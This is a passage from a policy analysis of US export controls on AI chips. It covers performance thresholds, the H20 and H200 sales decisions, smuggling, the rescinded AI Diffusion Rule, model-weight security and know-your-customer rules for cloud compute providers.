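By October 2023 BIS had learned that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the interconnect test, although one of the agency's replies to commenters mistakenly says that the test remains. In its place the rule introduced performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters. The strictest controls apply to data-center chips with either:

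- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

For somewhat weaker data-center chips, an exporter can notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether the government objects. This tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 if their density is at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is at least 3.2. In both cases the density must be below 5.92.

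The performance density limit stops a company from getting around the TPP limit by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. Suppose Nvidia had split the 826-square-millimeter A100 into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a customer could buy three times as many. But each would still have a density of about 6.0, so the rule would cover it.

Once the interconnect test was gone, the A800's TPP of 4,992 was enough on its own to bring the chip under the controls, though officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Lenovo Press records that the H800 was off the market by October 31, more than two weeks before the published rule was due to take effect.

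Nvidia soon had samples of a new chip for China, the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its performance density as 2.9, below the 3.2 limit. Nvidia kept the density this low by using the H100's full-size piece of silicon for a chip with about 15% of the H100's computing power. This is an expensive way to make a weak processor, so the density limit imposed a cost even on a chip that complied with it.

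| Chip | TPP | Interconnect, GB/s | Performance density | 2022 tests | 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |

In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), Patel, Nishball and Xie calculated that the H20 would still run large language models over 20% faster than the H100. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 could read its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100. TPP measures only arithmetic, so it missed this advantage. BIS had set out to limit training, and the gap became more serious as developers began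 to use much more compute for long chains of reasoning and reinforcement learning, in which models generate a great deal of text.

### Where the provisions came from

CSET had made a case for controlling this supply chain before BIS acted. *AI Chips* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, explained that specialized chips can be tens to thousands of times more efficient at AI work than ordinary processors, so anyone without them pays far more for the same result. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), by Khan and Carrick Flynn, argued that the US and its allies should deny China the equipment for making advanced chips, so that it would have to keep importing the chips. Governments could then refuse to supply particular buyers, such as the Chinese military.

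Like this proposal, the October 2022 rule restricted chipmaking tools. Khan later worked on technology policy in the Biden administration. BIS went further than Khan and Flynn on chips by requiring a license for every buyer in China. It reasoned that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which sales will help the military.

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, which it grouped into 78 topics. Commenters complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation," so they couldn't calculate their chips' scores reliably. BIS agreed. It credits its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which includes industry experts, with helping to develop the TPP definition. Exporters also persuaded BIS to list the categories of products containing covered chips instead of relying on a vague catch-all. In April 2024, BIS issued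 further clarifications in answer to questions from industry and others (*Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*).

Performance density appears to have been BIS's own idea. None of the 78 topics includes a request for it, and BIS presents it as a fix for a workaround it had identified. BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, citing press and other public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

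Two of the comments resemble arguments from compute governance research. One predicted that China would try every available route to stay at the frontier of AI, and that the pressure would grow as foreign chips improved. Another warned that Chinese companies could rent restricted computing power in other countries. BIS shared that concern and asked for ideas on how to address it, including customer checks by cloud providers. But its replies don't name the commenters, so they are poor evidence that a think tank changed the agency's position. For chips, research seems to have contributed more to the choice of target than to the wording of the tests.

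Enforcement proposals had less immediate success. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which CNAS published within days of the second rule, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald recommended a registry of chip owners, random inspections and more money for BIS. The rule instead relied mainly on license requirements for more countries and a list of warning signs for sellers.

### Memory controls, the H20 ban and the H200 licenses

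AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) restricted sales to China of stacks that transfer more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter, a limit that covered all the high-bandwidth memory then in production. The rule made it harder for Huawei and other Chinese companies to build their own AI chips. It did not cover memory sold as part of a finished AI chip, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

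A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed a gap in its controls on chip manufacturing, after silicon that TSMC had made for a Chinese customer turned up in Huawei's AI processors. From January 31, 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required manufacturers to presume that a chip made with advanced processes needs a license unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for it. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system also from January 2025, was a separate measure.

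In April 2025 the Trump administration required Nvidia to get a license to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the rule also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This corrected the main weakness of TPP and brought back the interconnect test that BIS had dropped. But the administration reversed the decision in July, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese demand was weak. The H20 brought in only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025).

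On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's specifications for the H200 imply a TPP of about 15,800 and list a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, both below the new limits. That TPP is more than three times the level at which a chip needs a license and almost seven times the H20's TPP.

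An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- China may receive no more than half as many units of a product as customers have received for use in the US.
- The exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use.

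Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that the chips pass through the US on the way from Taiwan to China, which lets the government inspect them and collect the 25% as an import duty.

The H200 was a generation old but still very useful. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used chips from the same generation, Hopper, according to a think tank cited by Asianet Newsable. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government then limited imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that is as much computing power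 as four million H20s.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia gave no reason. The January rule is still in force, so the decision was Nvidia's, and it could apply to resume sales.

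### The bills in Congress

This back-and-forth was possible because the administration can change license policy without asking Congress. Two bills now attached to the annual defense bill would limit that freedom. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Its current version gives US officials time to negotiate with allies, then directs the administration to apply American controls to foreign companies such as ASML. These companies would also need US permission to service restricted machines already in China.

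Maggie Eastland reported in early December 2026 that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to include both bills in the defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. Congress has yet to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for the past half century. The White House had added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act but had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

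A similar attempt failed a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the 2025 defense bill. Over the following year, the politics changed more than the technical arguments did, and Democrats won Congress in November 2026.

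The Match Act is the closer of the two bills to CSET's 2020 proposal, because it tries to get every country that makes the important tools to withhold them.

### Smuggling

Smuggled chips reduce the effect of any export control, and they are hard to count. Grunewald and Fist returned to the problem in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), again for CNAS, and estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The width of the range matters more than the median, because smuggling could be anything from a minor problem to a major source of China's computing power. If the median is right and the chips were all H100s, their combined TPP equaled that of about 940,000 H20s.

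Court cases show that large-scale smuggling happens, but not how common it is. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting American AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The prosecutors allege that the group set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. If that is true, on-site inspections can miss even a large diversion. BIS has also had few people to carry out inspections, and at one point had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

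Model weights are a newer source of evidence. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company can legally import. But the patterns can't show where the chips were, and a developer could have rented them in a foreign data center. BIS did not move to stop such rentals until November 2026.

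### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models are behind American ones, but by less than one would expect if the controls were holding China back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Both figures leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the gap between the leading laboratories may be wider.

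Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret, because a Chinese company that distills an American model benefits from computation the American developer paid for, and can stay close behind even when it is very short of chips. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. According to a Reuters report in November, one US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the small gap reflects access to American models more than access to chips.

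China's own chips also make it harder to judge the controls by how well Chinese models perform. A Chinese developer may use Huawei processors, Nvidia chips bought legally before a rule changed, smuggled chips and rented ones, and it seldom discloses the mix. A good model would have the same benchmark scores whether it was trained on smuggled chips, which would show that enforcement is weak, or on Huawei chips, which would suggest that the controls had kept American chips out but that China had found a substitute.

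Scores for the best model also don't measure much of what compute is used for. A country with fewer chips can concentrate them on one strong model and still be unable to serve as many users or run as many experiments. People in the Chinese industry describe a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president said the new rule "sets everyone back in China." These remarks are stronger evidence for a constraint than the three-month gap is against one, though they don't show how large it is.

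Nvidia's sales are also inconclusive. China's share of its revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable, but its Chinese revenue grew from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. During those years the controls made China buy worse chips, but it still bought a lot of them. Measuring the effect of the controls would require estimating how much compute Chinese companies have from every source and how much they would have bought without them.

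### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy Chinese ones, which funds better designs and gives programmers a reason to write software for those chips. Patel and colleagues reported in November 2023 that Huawei's Ascend 910B performed somewhere between the A100 and the H100, and that several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it. Tom's Hardware reports that this worry influenced the H200 decision, because officials hoped that selling an older chip would slow China's push for chip independence while Blackwell stayed off limits. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the press release on the January rule that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

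BIS accepted part of this criticism in 2023, saying that the rules might give Chinese suppliers an opening but that it had targeted items China needed and could not make. Supporters of the controls add that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019.

The H200 episode supports the case for the controls. Washington offered China a better chip than anything Huawei made, and Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. Selling more Nvidia chips cannot do much to weaken Huawei if the Chinese government decides how many get in. The controls may well have made Beijing more determined to protect its chipmakers, but lifting them for the H200 did not undo that.

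Chinese chipmakers are also limited more by production than by demand. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is only modestly more than the median estimate of how many were smuggled into China the year before. The controls on manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory directly restrict production. Selling China some chips while denying it the means to make its own would be close to what Khan and Flynn suggested in 2020. In 2022 the US restricted both, and so gave up much of the Chinese dependence on foreign chips that they had hoped to preserve.

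## The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, American chip controls applied to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended them to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, limited how much AI computing power most countries could import, set security standards for foreign data centers, and imposed the first export controls on model weights. The rule reads much like a compute governance paper, but BIS never enforced it.

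BIS worried that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits from the same models in the hands of vetted operators. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how American cloud companies needed more data centers than they could build at home and went wherever power was cheap, including places where Chinese companies rented capacity. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data-center capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3,500 by 2027. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was expected to lease 628 megawatts, enough to power several hundred thousand H100s.

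### What each country could import

The rule sorted the world into three groups:

- **Allies.** Companies based in the US or 18 allied countries, such as Japan, Germany and the UK, could import chips into any of those countries almost freely.
- **Embargoed countries.** For China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, BIS would normally refuse a license.
- **The middle group.** Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, could import chips up to a limit.

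Under the rule, a company's treatment depended on its ultimate parent's location as well as its own, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese company faced the same refusal as its parent.

BIS (2025) gave each middle-group country an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. TPP measures computing power, so one limit could cover any mix of chips. The allocation equaled about 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. BIS would generally approve licenses until a country reached its limit and refuse them afterward. A government could get up to twice the allocation by giving the US government security assurances.

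A cloud company based in Brazil, for example, would have had three ways to import chips. The table uses CSIS's conversions into H100s and into the B200, a newer Nvidia chip.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exemption, no license needed | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | 1,700 | 740 |
| Ordinary license | 790 million through 2027, shared by all buyers in Brazil | 50,000 | 22,000 |
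| Approval as a national operator | 5,064 million by 2027, for this company alone | 320,000 | 141,000 |

If the company wanted 5,000 H100s in one year, it could import 1,700 under the exemption and apply for a license for the other 3,300. Those 3,300 would use about 52 million TPP, or 7% of Brazil's allocation. A company with larger plans would need approval as an operator. Its limit would rise in steps, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 270,000 by the end of 2026, and its chips would not count against Brazil's allocation. These terms were meant to encourage foreign companies to adopt American security standards (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

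CSIS thought the allocations were meant to keep middle-group countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the basic allocation alone would not have ruled out a training run of that size. At 40% of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s could complete one in about two months, though a single company would have needed nearly all of its country's chips. Approved operators had far more chips, but the rule separately barred them from training closed models of that size outside the allied countries without permission.

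### Approved data-center operators

American and allied cloud companies could apply for a single approval to build data centers in any country that was not under embargo. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the US and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the US. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia, and would have needed to build in at least four countries outside the US and its allies to use the full 25% allowed there. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected this to put the company over the 7% limit.

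Operators from middle-group countries needed a separate approval for each country where they built, and their own government had to reach an arrangement with the US government. All approved operators had to meet the security rules for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and independent auditors would check their data centers against those rules every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators had to vet staff for ties to the Chinese government, remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from their supply chains, and report twice a year how many chips they had and where. National operators also had to explain how they would verify that the chips stayed in the country.

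The reporting duty resembled the registry of chip owners that Fist and Grunewald recommended in 2023. The duty would have covered only approved operators, but they would have held most of the large clusters outside the allied countries.

### The control on model weights

A country that cannot import enough chips to train a leading model could still steal or buy the weights of one. The rule therefore required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. BIS would normally refuse the license if the recipient was based outside the allied countries. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced on chips subject to American export controls.

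BIS exempted published model weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model, since there was little point in restricting a model when an equivalent was free to download. The threshold would have risen as open models improved, which avoids one problem with fixed compute thresholds. Open models now follow the best publicly available closed models so closely that the control might have covered little more than the newest closed models.

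The security duties for these weights closely resemble earlier research. RAND (2024) had studied how AI companies could protect weights from thieves ranging from amateurs to the best-resourced governments. It interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. It also set out five levels of security to defend against these attacks.

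RAND recommended putting weights behind interfaces that make them hard to copy. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, while its answers are tiny, so a connection just fast enough for the answers would take a very long time to leak the weights. The Diffusion Rule required operators to limit the output rate of every interface. If the weights could still leak through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a few narrow, carefully reviewed functions. For a model with one terabyte of weights, the six-month threshold corresponds to an output rate of about 63 kilobytes a second.

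RAND probably had some influence on the rule. The acknowledgments in its report thank Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser in the White House, so the ideas had at least one direct route to the government. But most of the rule's security text relies on existing federal standards, which BIS could have used without reading any AI research.

RAND's best-known paper on the framework itself, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), came out the day after the rule's release, too late to shape it. The paper explained the rule to policymakers and presented compute as the US's leverage over how AI spread. The country allocations relied on governments being able to count chips and withhold them, two properties described in the Sastry report, which Heim had co-written a year earlier.

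### Objections and defenses

Many of the objections came from friendly governments. The rule put only ten of the EU's 27 members in the allied group, although the EU is supposed to be a single market. It left out Poland and the Baltic states, which were among Washington's most loyal supporters in Europe. The European Commission complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, and said EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits.

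Nvidia and AMD argued that countries facing limits would turn to China. This was unlikely in the short run, because Huawei's chips were one to two generations behind and its limited production probably left few for export. CSIS worried more about the longer term. It thought rich middle-group countries might become less dependent on the US without buying Huawei chips, either by developing modest chips of their own or by building on Chinese open models, which need no American permission.

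The limits would also have become tighter in practice. The cap of 790 million TPP allowed the same total computing power whichever chips a country chose, but that total would have been a smaller share of the world's supply each year. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argued that the caps and ratios defied market logic and would probably become obsolete. BIS planned to review the allocations annually for the years after 2027, which would have been too late for a country that used up its allocation in 2025.

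The rule was also complex, with 41 dense pages in the Federal Register, three new license exceptions and two kinds of operator approval, each with its own conditions. CSIS counted 19 requirements for operators. American cloud companies already met many of them, while a new Malaysian or Indian company would have had to start from scratch. A local data center waiting for approval might have had to lease its space to an American company to pay its debts. CSIS thought this was intentional, because it would have tied other countries to American providers.

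Supporters replied that most countries would hardly notice the limits. By the estimates CSIS used, more than half of the world's AI data-center capacity was already in the US, and over three-quarters was in the US and allied countries. Parts of the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained, because buyers there had needed a license for even one advanced chip and under the rule could have imported 1,700 H100s a year without one. Some AI companies publicly backed the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. In April 2025, CNAS (2025) urged the new administration to keep protecting the American lead in compute and to find a better way to stop smuggling. These arguments support the rule's aims better than its details. For example, Brazil and Switzerland, neither of them known for smuggling on Malaysia's scale, got the same allocation, although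 Brazil has more than 20 times as many people.

### Law for 22 months, never enforced

BIS made the rule effective immediately but gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply, and until January 2026 for some of the security duties. It wanted to give them time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also gave the next administration nearly four months to decide whether to keep the rule before companies had to comply.

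CSIS expected President Trump to keep the rule and probably expand it, since it put pressure on China and gave Washington something to bargain with. Instead, on May 13, two days before the compliance date, the administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary Kessler told BIS's enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime, as Mondaq reports. The comment period was still open, and BIS had received 67 comments.

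The formal rescission came 18 months later in the interim final rule on remote access, effective November 19, 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's statement in the interim rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." The Diffusion Rule had been law for 22 months. Nobody had to comply during the first four, and BIS had promised not to enforce it for the rest.

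Measured by adoption, the rule would be one of the field's biggest successes, since it put country limits on compute, chip accounting and weight security into binding law in a single document. But its direct effect on chip shipments was close to zero. Some companies may have changed their plans while they expected to have to comply, but the rule's provisions were never tested in practice, so we can't tell from this experience whether the allocations would have reduced smuggling or pushed countries toward China. The experience does show that even a technically detailed rule can be easy to discard when an agency can stop applying it with an announcement and the companies and governments it affects mostly want it gone.

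### What came back

The Trump administration first replaced the worldwide system with separate deals, starting with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The deals kept the idea that governments should give security assurances in return for large numbers of chips. The US could negotiate these terms because its older controls, still in force, already required licenses for chip exports to most of the Middle East. The deals also added a commercial condition that the Diffusion Rule lacked. Buyers reportedly had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

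In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule to extend this approach to other countries. It denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, but the draft had a similar structure, with requirements that grew with the size of the purchase:

- Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. That is more than twice what the old low-volume exemption allowed.
- Medium-sized projects would need prior authorization and have to accept inspections by American officials.
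- A company installing 200,000 or more in one country would need a government agreement and have to invest in the US. By CSIS's conversion, that many GB300s is about 15 times a country's old allocation.

Commerce withdrew the draft in March.

The November 2026 rule on remote access revived other elements of the Diffusion Rule. It uses aggregate TPP, the summed TPP of a group of chips, to decide when a data center serving Chinese companies needs a license. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which were all in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, and exempts American companies there if their suppliers report each month. The title of one law firm's note, Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), refers to the resemblance.

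The new limit of 12 million TPP counts only computing power provided to companies from China and other embargoed countries, whereas the old low-volume exemption counted every chip a buyer imported in a year. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new limit is less than half the old exemption and predicts that more companies will exceed it, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A Brazilian cloud company with no customers from embargoed countries could have 100,000 chips without reaching the limit, though importing them would still require a license.

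The country allocations did not return, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the approved-operator program is gone too. The control on model weights was also rescinded, which ended the detailed US export requirements for protecting those weights. The EU's AI Act still requires developers of systemic-risk models to secure them, but in much more general terms.

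## Customer checks and remote access to cloud computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American AI chip could usually rent one in another country. Export controls applied to shipments, and a customer who rents computing power receives no chip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity in this way fell outside the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

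The October 2023 chip rule required a license for shipments to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether chips rented to a Chinese company counted as "for" that company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Some of those chips probably reached China illegally, though Chinese companies that could rent chips abroad had little reason to smuggle them.

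Researchers wanted to start by finding out who was renting computing power. A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a provider to establish who a customer is and who owns it before serving it. Banks have long made such checks to prevent money laundering, and Microsoft had suggested something similar for AI. Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at GovAI, worked out the idea in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

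### How the 2023 proposal would work

The scheme would cover both American and foreign customers, but only those who use a great deal of compute. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached. The government would review the threshold regularly.

A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses without looking at the customer's work, because it already bills by the chip-hour. Suppose the threshold is the compute used to train GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 running at full speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the threshold is roughly 5.6 million H100-hours, or 5,000 chips for 46 days. The provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, which a customer using 5,000 chips would reach on days 23 and 37. If the customer reached the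 threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access.

Chip-hours overstate the compute used to train a model. Chips never run at full speed for weeks, and a project can use two to four times as much compute as its final training run because developers experiment first. Some customers would therefore be checked even though their models were well below the threshold, but an identity check is a small burden. The provider would usually know about a large project long before the chip-hours added up, because a customer who wants thousands of connected chips has to negotiate with a sales team.

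The checks themselves resemble those for opening a large business bank account. The provider would:

- record the company's registration, address, directors and board members
- identify everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, with their birth dates, nationalities and identification numbers
- compare these details with government registries
- ask what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet it
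- watch for changes, such as a customer who said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one
- keep a record of each decision to provide or refuse compute above the threshold.

The provider would keep most customers' details to itself and report only customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. A company might fit the profile because its funding was unclear, its directors had ties to a country of concern, or it had asked for far more compute than the leading models normally need. Such a request could warn officials about an unusually large training run before it began.

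The government could then order a provider to pause or end the access of a customer that had broken the rules, and could fine providers that failed to carry out the checks. Egan and Heim also wanted BIS to require a license before a provider sold above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations under special export restrictions. They opposed the blanket ban on renting to China that a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They argued that a ban was unnecessary because providers could end a rental, and that it would give Chinese customers a reason to rent elsewhere or develop their own chips.

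Banks' experience with customer checks suggests two problems for such a scheme. American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and many banks ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Also, when banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000, customers split their transactions into smaller ones to avoid being reported. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among several accounts or providers. A single training run is difficult to divide this way because the chips need fast connections, but experiments and smaller jobs are easier to separate. To catch this, providers would have to compare customer lists, which American antitrust law might restrict. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that would reveal only the names that appear on both lists.

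### What a cloud provider can tell about a customer's work

An identity check establishes who the customer is, but a rule about training also requires the provider to know what the customer is running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider could probably work out the type of job (such as training a large model or running a finished one) and the amount of compute it used from data that providers largely already have, including billing records and basic technical data about the hardware.

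Training a large model typically takes one large block of tightly connected chips running for weeks or months. A service that answers users' questions can run on smaller groups of chips, and its load rises and falls with demand. Egan and Heim suggested that traffic between the chips might also help distinguish the two.

The privacy objection is that if the US made its cloud companies monitor their customers more closely, customers with the most valuable secrets might choose a foreign competitor. Companies put secrets in the cloud on the understanding that the provider won't look at them, and some providers sell "confidential computing," which uses hardware to make the customer's data unreadable to the provider. Heim and colleagues reply that the provider would not need to read any code, training data or model weights, since it can estimate the type and size of a job from the outside.

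This answers most of the objection to rules about size, but not to rules about content. A provider can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that future confidential computing services will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. They also list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. A customer who knows which patterns a provider looks for can try to change them. Even without evasion, parts of a modern training run may look from the outside like ordinary use of a finished model, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate text.

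The same paper suggests that providers could also enforce rules by refusing to serve developers who lack a required license. At that point the US government had taken only the first step, proposing that providers identify their foreign customers.

### The January 2024 proposed rule

The US government first took an interest in cloud customers because of foreign hackers, who could rent an American server, attack from it and move to another before investigators caught up. In January 2021, President Trump used emergency economic powers to issue Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 later added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models and extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

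The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both sets of instructions in one proposed rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Every American provider would need a written customer identification program. The provider would first check whether a customer and its owners were all American, and if they were, it would have nothing more to do. For a foreign customer, it would have to collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would also have to verify the customer's identity and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

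The proposal had a separate requirement for reporting AI training. A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign customer that could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). This would apply if the provider knew about the training or was aware of a high probability of it. The report would identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Commerce planned to define the models in later guidance, so providers commenting on the proposal could not tell exactly which training runs they would have to report.

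The department would also have gained the power to restrict or prohibit accounts for customers in a foreign country if it found that many people there were using American cloud services for attacks. It could have done the same to an individual or company with a pattern of such behavior.

This rule differed greatly from Egan and Heim's design, although the two overlap. Its identity checks had no compute threshold and covered even free trials, so a student in Nairobi who wanted one small server would have had to give the same basic information as a company renting 10,000 chips. Yet an American startup could have trained the world's largest model on rented chips without any check under this rule. Order 14110 separately required that startup to report to the government, but the government would have had no report from the cloud provider to compare with the startup's own account.

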